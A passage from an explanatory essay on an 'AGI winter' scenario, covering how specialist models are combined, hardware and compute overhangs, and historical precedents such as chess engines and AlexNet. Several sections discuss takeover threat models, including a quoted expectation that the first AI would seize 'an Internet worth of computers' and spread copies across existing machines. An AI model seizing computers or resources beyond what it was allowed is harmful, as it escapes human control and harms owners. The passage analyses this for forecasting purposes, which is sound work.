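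The most important assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the coordinator completely misunderstands one kind of request, which makes up a twentieth of all projects, and handles the rest perfectly. Hand-offs still succeed 95% of the time on average, but so do whole projects. Improving the coordinator to 99% then raises the project success rate from 95% to 99%, which is not a leap. If each project instead has exactly one failed hand-off, every project fails. An average of 95% per hand-off is compatible with any project success rate from zero to 95%, and an average of 99% with any rate from 80% to 99%.

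Shared errors also weaken the checks. A second try doesn't help if it repeats the first mistake, and a checker with the same blind spot as the coordinator won't catch the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models tend to agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

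If different teams trained specialist systems from scratch on different data, the systems might share fewer mistakes. But most of today's narrow products are built on a few general models, and may well inherit the same errors. Some checks, such as running a proof checker, a program's tests or a laboratory experiment, do not depend on a language model's judgement. Collections of specialists will therefore probably become reliable sooner in mathematics and programming than in fields such as law, where the only quick check is often another opinion.

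## How specialist models are combined in practice

AI developers already combine specialist models, mostly in four ways. They train one model to imitate several specialists, merge the specialists' weights, build a larger model that sends each piece of text to the most suitable specialist, or use separate models together.

In nearly all of this work, the specialists are copies of one general model that developers have trained further in different fields. The AGI winter scenario requires combining models with no common origin, such as a chess engine and a protein model, which is harder.

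### Distillation from several teachers

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, can also use several specialist teachers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a separate copy of one base model in each of six fields, including mathematics and programming. This training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The specialists then produced worked answers, and DeepSeek trained its final model on them. According to the report, the final model then performed just below each specialist in that specialist's field, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

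A student that sees only its teachers' answers gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The Chinese company Xiaomi avoids this in a method that *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes. The student writes an answer itself. At each point, the teacher for that field then supplies its own probabilities for the next word. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which this sum over all possible next words *w* measures:

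D = Σ S(w) × ln(S(w) / T(w))

S(w) is the student's probability for a word and T(w) is the teacher's. If the student gives "six" and "seven" a 50% chance each, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51. D falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

Xiaomi compared the student with the best available teacher on twelve tests. These are five of the results, as scores out of 100.

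| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming problems | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Customer service using software tools | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Repairing real software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Finding obscure facts on the web | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of the twelve tests, usually by less than a point. Xiaomi claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every field, but by its own figures the student made less than a third of the possible gain on web searches, and its score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

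Success also depends heavily on the details of training. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) distilled specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions into one small student model. With the simplest version of the method, the student achieved only 35.6% of the improvement that the three specialists had made over their common starting point. The main problem was that instruction tasks have short answers. These tasks made up 20.3% of the total but supplied only 0.99% of the words that the student learned from, so mathematics and programming crowded them out. After Gao and colleagues rebalanced the training, the student achieved 83.4% of the specialists' improvement.

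A student can also learn several skills without being able to use them together. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled pairs of skills into an 8-billion-parameter model. After training in programming and in reading long documents, the student did better on tests of each skill. But on programming tasks with very long inputs, it did about as well as before and worse than either teacher. Across three pairs of skills, it scored 18–24% below the best teacher on tasks that needed both skills.

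Distillation improved the student's individual skills, the spikes on the 2014 radar chart, but not its ability to combine them. The teachers were stronger general models that could do the combined tasks better than the student, so the skill was there to be learned. Wang and colleagues also found that students trained on easier mathematics often got worse at competition problems. Using stronger teachers and broader training data together eliminated that decline. The same changes might help with combined tasks, but someone would have to supply training examples that resemble those tasks.

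Distilling specialists into one model has become a normal step in building general models. For its next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used Xiaomi's kind of distillation instead of its earlier stage of training all the skills together. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and lists other developers with similar methods. Xiaomi suggests repeating the cycle by giving each merged student specialist training to produce the next set of teachers. Developers make these specialists from a general model in order to merge them back into one, unlike the separate specialists of the AGI winter scenario.

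### Weight merging

A model's parameters are also called its weights. Developers can sometimes combine models by doing arithmetic on the weights, with no further training. The simplest method, task arithmetic, starts from a base model with weights W₀ and several versions of it, W₁, W₂ and so on, that developers have trained further. It adds up the changes:

W = W₀ + λ × [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + …]

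The constant λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. With λ = 1, if one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after training in mathematics and 0.49 after training in programming, it becomes 0.52 in the merged model. The merged model is no larger than the base model.

Combining specialists can work well when they are designed for it. Gao and colleagues used task arithmetic to combine the same three specialists and kept 71.7% of their improvement, about twice as much as with the simplest form of distillation.

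Merging works much less well on models that people have trained for their own purposes. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took twelve publicly available versions of each of four open models, merged them in groups of two to twelve using six methods, and tested the results on 16 sets of questions. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, and its average gain was generally below 1%. The study's setup is closer to the scenario, in which a newcomer finds ready-made specialists that nobody designed to fit together. However, the tests were broad, so they may have missed gains in the specialists' own fields.

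Weight merging normally requires models that were trained from the same earlier model, because a neural network can arrange the same calculation in many ways. For example, a tiny network might take two positive numbers, x and y, and calculate x − y. Its first internal unit receives x and contributes it with a weight of +1, while its second receives y and contributes it with a weight of −1. Another network might give the same results with the two units swapped. If an engineer averages the two networks' weights, each unit receives half of x plus half of y and contributes it with a weight of zero, so the merged network always outputs zero.

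Copies of a trained model start with their units in the same places, and modest further training rarely moves them far. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this shared starting point the most important condition for successful merging.

Engineers can try to match up the units before merging. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, did this with five versions of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. The merged models performed much better than those made by plain averaging, but still far worse than the originals. Since even these closely related models merged badly, the method has little chance of working on unrelated systems.

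*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) reports the best recent result for merging networks without a common ancestor. The method reorders one network's units so that each network's weights have little effect on the other's signals, and then adds the weights together. The paper uses it to merge a network that recognised handwritten digits with one that recognised clothing.

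But both networks were small image classifiers with the same design, whereas chess engines and protein models have different designs. The merged network also behaves roughly as if the two originals were running side by side and adding up their answers. It has both skills, but the method does not connect them.

### Routing among separately trained experts

A mixture-of-experts model works like the translation system that Drexler described. A router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Developers usually train all the experts together, but *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes how to build such a model from separately trained specialists. Developers copy a general language model, train each copy on one field, and install parts of the copies as experts in a new model. They average the remaining parts, then train the whole model further so that the router learns which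 expert to use.

That last step requires access to everyone's data, which a hospital or a bank might refuse to share. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement. Each data owner receives the same public model and trains one new expert alongside a frozen copy of it. Each expert therefore learns to work with the public model, which makes it compatible with the other experts even though they are never trained together. Each expert also has a list of numbers that represents its field, and the router compares these lists with each token, much as Drexler proposed matching tasks to services.

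Shi and colleagues used a small version with four experts, including the public model, to measure the effect of training with the frozen copy. Scores are out of 100, and the average covers eight groups of tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Programming specialist | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
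| Combined model | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| Combined model, experts trained without the frozen copy | 19.3 | 10.3 | 38.8 |

The combined model kept all of the mathematics specialist's ability and most of the programming specialist's. Training the experts without the frozen copy removed most of the benefit, even though they all started from the same public model. A shared starting model was therefore not enough, and the experts also had to be trained for the merger. The owners of rival narrow systems would have little reason to do that during an AGI winter unless they planned to combine them.

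Combining the models sometimes produced abilities that none of them had alone. In a larger version with seven specialists, each specialist scored below the public model's 68.7 on a group of multiple-choice tests, but the combined model scored 70.8. The improvement is small, and the tests mostly cover common sense and school science.

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model are parts of a single model, unlike the teachers that Xiaomi distilled, which were complete models. MiMo-V2-Flash has 256 such experts in nearly every layer. The experts are trained together, so they need not correspond to fields that a person would recognise. *RouterInterp* (2026) cites research that found little difference in how Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, distributed text from different sources among its experts.

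Other models show more specialisation. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that its experts favour particular kinds of data, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds experts with narrow jobs, such as handling legal citations. Even these experts are parts of one general model and could not work on their own. The success of mixture-of-experts models is therefore poor evidence that independent narrow systems would combine well.

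### Teams of agents

In a team of agents, the models stay separate and exchange messages. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. The other three used a central coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. Each team had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with. The 260 combinations they tested covered six sets of tasks, five of which appear below.

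| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks divide naturally into parts that separate agents can handle. One agent can study news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these one after another and may not get far with any of them.

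In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent can look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three turns. The teams of agents split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and making the object. The first two jobs added nothing, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up computing that the agents needed for planning.

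Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%. Teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern lasts, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks as general models improve.

The equal budgets also held the teams back, because each member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. A well-funded company could give every agent as much computing as it needed. The small losses in software repair may be due to chance, since each comparison used only 20 problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may coordinate better.

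The 17-fold increase in errors that Kim and colleagues found in teams without checking refers to wasted work in the agents' records, not failed tasks. In the same experiments, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Newer work also finds that coordination requires more processing as teams grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on building applications. The amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This measures the amount of processing rather than the quality of the software, so a larger team could still be worthwhile for an urgent project.

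### Joining unlike systems

Teams have a great advantage in this scenario because their members need not share a design or derive from the same model. A language model can send a chess engine a position in standard notation and read the move it returns. It can also send a protein model a sequence of amino acids as letters and receive a file of coordinates. Xiaomi's kind of distillation would not work here because neither the chess engine nor the protein model produces probabilities for the next word. Engineers could train a language model on a chess engine's games written as text, but the language model would then have to learn chess for itself.

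When a language model uses a tool, the tool supplies the special skill, but the model has to recognise that the tool is relevant, put the question in the right form and work out what the answer means for the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, every agent that did this was a general model.

Xiaomi's programming agent shows how much a combined system can depend on its general language model. The agent has three simple tools, which let it run commands, edit files and declare the job finished. Running commands lets it use ordinary software, such as the tests that come with a program. Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 programming tasks with these tools, and the resulting specialist scored 74.2 on software repair, up from 67.8 before the training. The tools do not learn, so the improvement came from the language model.

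Shi and colleagues tested a simpler coordinator, a general language model that reads each question and passes it to one of their specialists. The system scored 41.5 in mathematics when a version of OLMo 2 chose the specialist, but only 21.5 when a version of Llama 3.1 chose among the same specialists, apparently because Llama often picked the wrong one. These specialists were derived from the same original model, but the method doesn't combine or change their weights, so it could also choose between unrelated systems such as a chess engine and a protein model.

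Replacing a poor coordinator can therefore make a lot of existing ability usable at once, as the scenario requires. But the better coordinator still scored below the 50.4 that the mathematics specialist scored alone. A coordinator that only chooses among specialists cannot produce an answer that none of them could give.

By definition, a late AGI could also break up problems and connect the results. Calling a tool doesn't require retraining it, so on its first day the AGI could use every narrow system it had access to, including superhuman ones. This is the strongest support in current practice for the 2014 fear of a system that starts far above human level in many fields. The AGI would have to rely on its own intelligence for problems that no existing tool covers or that need several skills at once.

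## What builds up while general AI stands still

A late AGI could use narrow AI tools from its first day, and it might also benefit from computers, training methods and data that had accumulated while general AI made no progress. Most discussion of this kind of surplus, known as an overhang, concerns hardware. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, contrasts two cases. If enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone writes the software, the first such system will soon have many copies, but if the hardware is still expensive then, powerful systems will stay rare for a while.

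### Four kinds of overhang

The simplest thing to build up is computing power. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined that it keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. Once someone found them, copies of the AI could spread across existing machines until they outnumbered people, and each copy might think thousands of times faster than a person.

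Part of this overhang would exist even without a winter. Hippke (2020) points out in *Measuring hardware overhang* that training a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it. Suppose that training a model takes as much computing as running one copy for 100,000 years. A data centre that finished the training in three months could then run 400,000 copies simultaneously.

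Algorithms also accumulate, if they transfer from narrow AI to general AI. A faster way to run neural networks helps both protein models and language models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much work. Narrow AI companies would keep paying for some such improvements during an AGI winter. But a method that exploits the rules of one field, such as a chess program's database of solved endgames, would not help a general system.

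A third kind is connected machines that an AI could take over without paying for them. The investor Jaan Tallinn, quoted in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), expected the first AI to find "an Internet worth of computers" that it could seize and adapt. Many of those computers might be useless to it. Hippke notes that older personal computers can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to run a large model however good the software is. If AGI needs specialised chips, the overhang includes only the machines that have them.

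Data is the fourth thing that could build up. In his book, Bostrom suggested that an AI able to read well might improve quickly by reading the whole internet. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a later thread of the 2014 reading group, asked why such a system would not have read most of it already while learning to read. Language models did in fact learn from internet text long before they approached human ability. Other kinds of data, such as laboratory measurements and driving records, could still build up during a future AGI winter, but their owners might not share them.

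The same participant thought the objection applied to hardware. If computers are cheap and helpful, developers should be using a lot of them before their systems reach human level. Someone replied that a system below human level might be unable to use the extra resources at all. That is possible, but then the explanation for the jump is the missing piece that lets the system use the resources, rather than the overhang.

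### The argument that a later arrival is faster

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) linked when AI arrives to how fast change follows. They started from a forecast by several well-known researchers that cheap hardware would lead to human-level software within about two decades. In a summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that the link between hardware and AI looked weak in many fields. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

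Progress may depend on rare ideas that have to come one after another. In that case, 10,000 researchers probably cannot do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

Shulman and Sandberg then compared hardware and ideas as the bottleneck to human-level AI. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They cannot run many more copies until hardware improves, so at first the intelligence explosion goes no faster than progress in chips. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving long after it is good enough to run such an AI. Suppose that a project's budget buys twice as much compute every two years. If the project finds the right algorithm twenty years after it could first afford to run one copy of the AI, it can run 1,024 copies. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an AI that arrives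 late and takes off smoothly.

This is the best argument for the build-up link, but the assumption that makes AI late also reduces how much the spare hardware can help it. If progress in AI depends on ideas that come one after another, a thousand copies of a new AI would face the same limit as a thousand human researchers. Thinking faster would help them more than adding copies, and they would still have to wait for experiments.

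Modern training also weakens the contrast between an early and a late arrival. Training an AI now costs so much more than running it that even one built early, at the limit of its makers' budget, would have many copies on its first day. In 2010 it was natural to assume that a project able to afford one human-level AI could run only one. A late arrival would still increase the number of copies, but a large population of AIs no longer depends on it.

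### Competition for the machines

The person whose reply led to the revised scenario in 2014 agreed that capability would jump more abruptly if human-level software appeared while a lot of hardware was doing much less valuable work, but could not see why a winter would cause this. How much hardware a new AI takes over depends on what it can earn with each machine compared with what the machine's current users earn.

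Suppose there are a hundred identical computers, and an improved AI can earn $25 a day on each instead of $15. If every current use earns between $18 and $22 a day, the AI goes from being worth running on none of the computers to all of them. If the current uses are spread evenly from $1 to $100 a day, the same improvement makes it worth running on only ten more. The reply called this spread the flatness of the distribution, and argued that there was no apparent reason why slow progress in AI should make it flatter.

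The revised scenario arguably makes the takeover harder. If narrow systems have become superhuman in drug design, engineering and finance, the computers running them are doing extremely valuable work. A new general AI would have to outbid the current users of those computers or persuade the owners that it could do the same work better, so even suitable, connected machines could be too expensive.

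A high price would encourage chipmakers and data-centre firms to expand, as the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 6* points out, but expanding takes time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. An AI that relied on new construction would therefore not take off within months, so the sudden version of the scenario needs machines that already exist.

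### Five years without growth in spending

If compute keeps getting cheaper during a winter, a project that starts afterwards can buy more of it with the same budget. Suppose the winter lasts five years and the new project has the same budget as the leading project had before it. If the compute that a dollar buys rises by 35% a year, the new project can buy 1.35^5, or about 4.5, times as much. If chip investment also slumps and the rate falls to 15%, it can buy about twice as much. Without a winter, the leading budget might have doubled every year. At the 35% rate, the leading project's compute would then have grown 2.7-fold a year, or about 143-fold over the five years.

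The winter leaves the leading project with far less compute than it would otherwise have had, but it may produce a larger jump in compute from one large model to the next. In the boom, a laboratory that trains one large model a year uses 2.7 times as much compute each time, and people can watch what each increase does. The first large model after the winter uses 4.5 times as much as any before it, provided chips keep improving quickly. If chips improve by only 15% a year, it uses 2.0 times as much, a smaller jump than those in the boom.

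If AI funding collapsed, chips would be less likely to keep improving now than in 2010. Manufacturers first designed graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now train most AI, for graphics and games (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Gamers paid for their development whether or not AI succeeded. Today AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the reason they have become so powerful, so a collapse in AI spending would also reduce the money for better chips. Moving some of that spending to narrow AI would soften the reduction, but the narrow AI companies that raised billions in 2026 spend very little compared with the developers of general models.

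Epoch AI has measured the rates. *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. *Trends in GPU price-performance* tracks GPUs in general over a longer period. The last column applies each rate to the five-year winter.

| Measurement | Yearly growth in compute per dollar | Compute for the same money after five years |
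|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 7.3 times |
| AI chips sold, 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 1.3 times |
| GPUs for machine learning, longer record | about 40% | 5.3 times |
| All GPUs, longer record | about 33% | 4.1 times |

The 49% figure has a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%, which over five years gives 4.7 to 12.6 times the compute. The second row shows why the average may mislead. Buyers got little more for their money until Nvidia's Blackwell generation began to replace its predecessor, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. A chipmaker that lost its largest customers might postpone its next generation, and a five-year winter could then pass with hardly any improvement in performance per dollar.

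Even 7.3-fold growth is modest by recent standards. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so 7.3-fold growth took only about 15 months. Most of that growth came from spending, as the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year, far faster than chips improved. Forecasters who predict a compute slowdown already expect budgets to rise more slowly, but a winter would end the growth in spending and leave chip improvements as the remaining source.

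Raw computing speed also overstates what the newer chips can do. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their main memory took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, chips become about 11 times faster at arithmetic over five years, but the size and speed of their memory grow a little under threefold. A program that spends most of its time fetching data from memory would gain much less than the figures in the table suggest.

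The small project in the 2014 comment would be especially far behind. With 1% of the pre-winter leaders' budget and chips improving at 49% a year, it would have about 7% of the leaders' old compute after five years and would need more than eleven years to match it. A small group could therefore set off the explosion only if its discovery used compute far more efficiently than earlier methods did, or if success immediately attracted a great deal of money. In the second case, the largest part of the increase in compute would come from the return of spending. Raising the budget from 1% of the old level to 100% multiplies compute by 100, while five years of better chips multiply it by about seven.

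### Idle data centres and ageing chips

That money would buy compute quickly only if the machines were available, and a crash might leave plenty of them. Investment in AI data centres, their hardware and their networks reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that dominated AI in 2023 and 2024. Meta plans a site more than twice that size by January 2028.

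If the owners of such sites went bankrupt, their creditors would rent out the machines for anything above the cost of running them. Low rents would attract uses that had not been worthwhile before, so much of the world's AI hardware would be doing work of little value. The 2014 reply set this condition for an abrupt takeover. A winter that began with a financial crash could therefore create an overhang, even though slow progress in AI alone would not.

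That overhang would shrink quickly. Epoch AI cautions that its sales figures don't measure working capacity, partly because old chips have depreciated. Suppose every chip works for five years, and purchases grew 2.5-fold a year before the crash, as the computing power of newly sold chips has since 2024. Most of the capacity would then be very new when the crash came. If purchases stopped completely, about 95% of it would still work after two years, 85% after three, 61% after four and none after five.

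Purchases would probably fall rather than stop, and some chips would last longer. But old chips become uneconomic to run before they break. The power draw of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled only about every 15 years, so nearly all of their extra speed has come without extra electricity. If that continued, a new chip at the end of a five-year winter would do about nine times as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as one from the start, and an owner might switch off the old chip even if it had been free.

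The buildings and their power connections would last longer than the chips. A project that found the missing piece in the fifth year could put new chips into an existing site and avoid most of the two years of construction. But if chip manufacturers had closed production lines during the slump, getting the new chips would be slow.

The two sources of spare compute therefore peak at different times. Idle machines are most plentiful in the first few years after a crash, before chips have improved much. Cheap new compute builds up much more slowly, and only if somebody keeps paying for better chips. If a discovery came two years into a winter, the idle data centres would be the more important source, but after ten years they would hardly matter.

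### Pauses in other technologies

If overhangs are common, the records of other technologies should show steady progress, then a pause while some important input keeps improving, and then a burst that catches up with the old trend. Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs, counting only pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban. The graphs came from a database of 135 technologies, most with records of cost and production, and from 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced abruptly.

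The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them from the late 1950s. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Fast cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the pause in record-setting did not slow the engines' development. Heninger doubts that a pause in AI would leave chip development similarly unaffected.

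Heninger also considered the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Production methods improved elsewhere during those years, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. There were no good price data to settle the question.

The search was designed to test what would happen after a deliberate pause in AI. In the AGI winter scenario, general AI stalls because researchers lack an idea, so the most relevant cases are those Heninger set aside because the pause came from the technology itself. Optical cables are the best example. The amount of data a cable carries multiplied by the distance grew steadily through three generations, paused, and then rose fast enough to return to the earlier trend. Most new generations had needed one important change, but the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived later and brought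 a larger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow periods, when an old design was nearing its limits, and fast periods after a new design.

These cases show that a missing piece can hold a technology back, and that supplying it can release several years of delayed progress. They are weaker evidence for an explosion. The cables caught up with their old trend without rising far above it, and the case study of telecommunications found no jump in optical fibre equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. An AI that could improve itself might behave differently, because cables had no such ability. Heninger's search also gives no probability, because it doesn't count all the pauses in those graphs.

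### Modern chess programs on old computers

Another way to look for an overhang is to estimate how well current software would have performed on older computers. Hippke did this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program that uses no neural network. Hippke had it play thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs, then worked out which computers would have run it at each speed. For comparison, Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

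Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%. In the first version of the experiment, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, about 2,850 points, on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Hippke estimated that better algorithms had improved play at most as much as 100 to 1,000 times more compute would have.

Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measurements of how many positions Stockfish could examine per second on old processors. In this version, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a typical 1997 computer. The chess programs available in those years did not reach that level on desktop machines until about 2006. The overhang was therefore about ten years, down from about 15 in the first version.

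Hippke also ran the reverse test with a 2013 and a 2021 version of Stockfish. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Good desktop processors became only eight times faster in that period. Hippke attributed 50–70% of the improvement in play to better algorithms and the rest to hardware. The games were very short, and the result might differ in longer ones.

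These experiments show that hardware can be good enough for a task years before anyone has the software. They also show that even a large overhang may not cause a sudden jump by itself. People already had the spare capacity on their desks in 1997, but no single discovery released it. Programmers used it up gradually as they improved how their programs evaluated positions, searched and used processors. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018.

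Extra hardware also helped less as the program got stronger. In a second experiment, Hippke started at 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly halved that number.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Each row has a sixteenth of the compute of the row above. A 16-fold increase adds 899 points at the bottom of the table, enough to turn an amateur into a grandmaster, but only 97 at the top. According to a *Summary* of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad makes the same objection to the intelligence explosion in general, arguing that enormous gains in hardware over fifty years have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. If general AI resembles chess in this respect, an overhang would matter a lot for a weak system and much less for one already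 far above human level.

Chess may be a poor guide to neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around one, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to play equally well on a computer from the late 1990s, and larger networks might not run on such a machine at all. Most tasks also lack a rating that people have recorded for decades, so nobody can easily repeat the experiment for, say, scientific research.

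### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts also studied sudden progress, whether or not it followed a pause. Its researchers chose 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure has been rising by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

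*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About a third of the trends studied had at least one such jump. On average a trend had only one per thousand years, partly because some of the records go back to antiquity, but these jumps made up 14% of total progress. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for any new technology.

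The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how ability can build up out of sight. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. Aeroplanes became steadily faster, but this had no effect on the Atlantic speed record because none could fly far enough. When one could, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range was like the missing piece in the scenario, except that anyone who followed both range and speed could have predicted the jump.

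Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. They released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that by the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, building them was already worth a huge effort, and that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so there was no small version to develop first. The bomb is the closest precedent for a late discovery that causes a sudden jump in capability, but it came from a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, not from a small group. The jump was also much smaller in cost-effectiveness, because the bomb was not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction.

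Jumps often marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, when researchers found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvins, the record temperature jumped by 140 years' worth of progress and then rose more than ten times as fast as before. In the scenario, an initial jump in AI would also be followed by faster progress, which would make it dangerous.

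Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance. General intelligence is among the broadest measures, which counts against a jump. But smooth records may partly reflect how researchers work. A commenter on *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argued that people publish every small gain on a well-known test, which makes the curve smoother, but that this smoothness does little to rule out a jump just before AGI.

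### AlexNet

AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, is the AI case that most resembles the scenario. While neural networks were out of favour, people who played video games had paid for faster and faster graphics chips. *ImageNet & the GPU Revolution* describes how researchers adapted those chips to train networks at a practical speed. AlexNet combined the chips with the old idea of neural networks and a large new collection of labelled photographs.

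In the annual ImageNet contest, programs had to label photographs. AlexNet got 16.4% of them wrong, while every other team from 2010 to 2012 got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equaled three years of earlier progress if the error rate falls in a straight line, or four or six years if, as seems more realistic, each further reduction is harder than the last. The contest had been running for only two years, so nobody knows what the earlier trend was, and Grace therefore does not count AlexNet among the clear jumps.

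Progress afterwards was fast but spread over several years. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) gives the best error rate for each year, counted slightly differently.

| Year | Best error rate |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 15.3% |
| 2013 | 11.2% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

The error rate fell by a larger proportion in 2015 (46%) than in the breakthrough year of 2012 (41%).

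AlexNet shows that an overhang from an unrelated industry can help an old idea succeed, as the build-up link requires, but not that the whole overhang is released at once. Four years after the breakthrough, Shakirov observed that the best papers in the field usually used no more than several dozen GPUs, although half a billion dollars would have bought 64,000. Researchers already had methods that worked and could in principle have used about a thousand times more hardware, but no one was willing to fund them at that scale. Investors supplied the money over the following years, as each larger model gave them a reason to pay for the next.

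## What could turn a stagnation into a sudden takeoff

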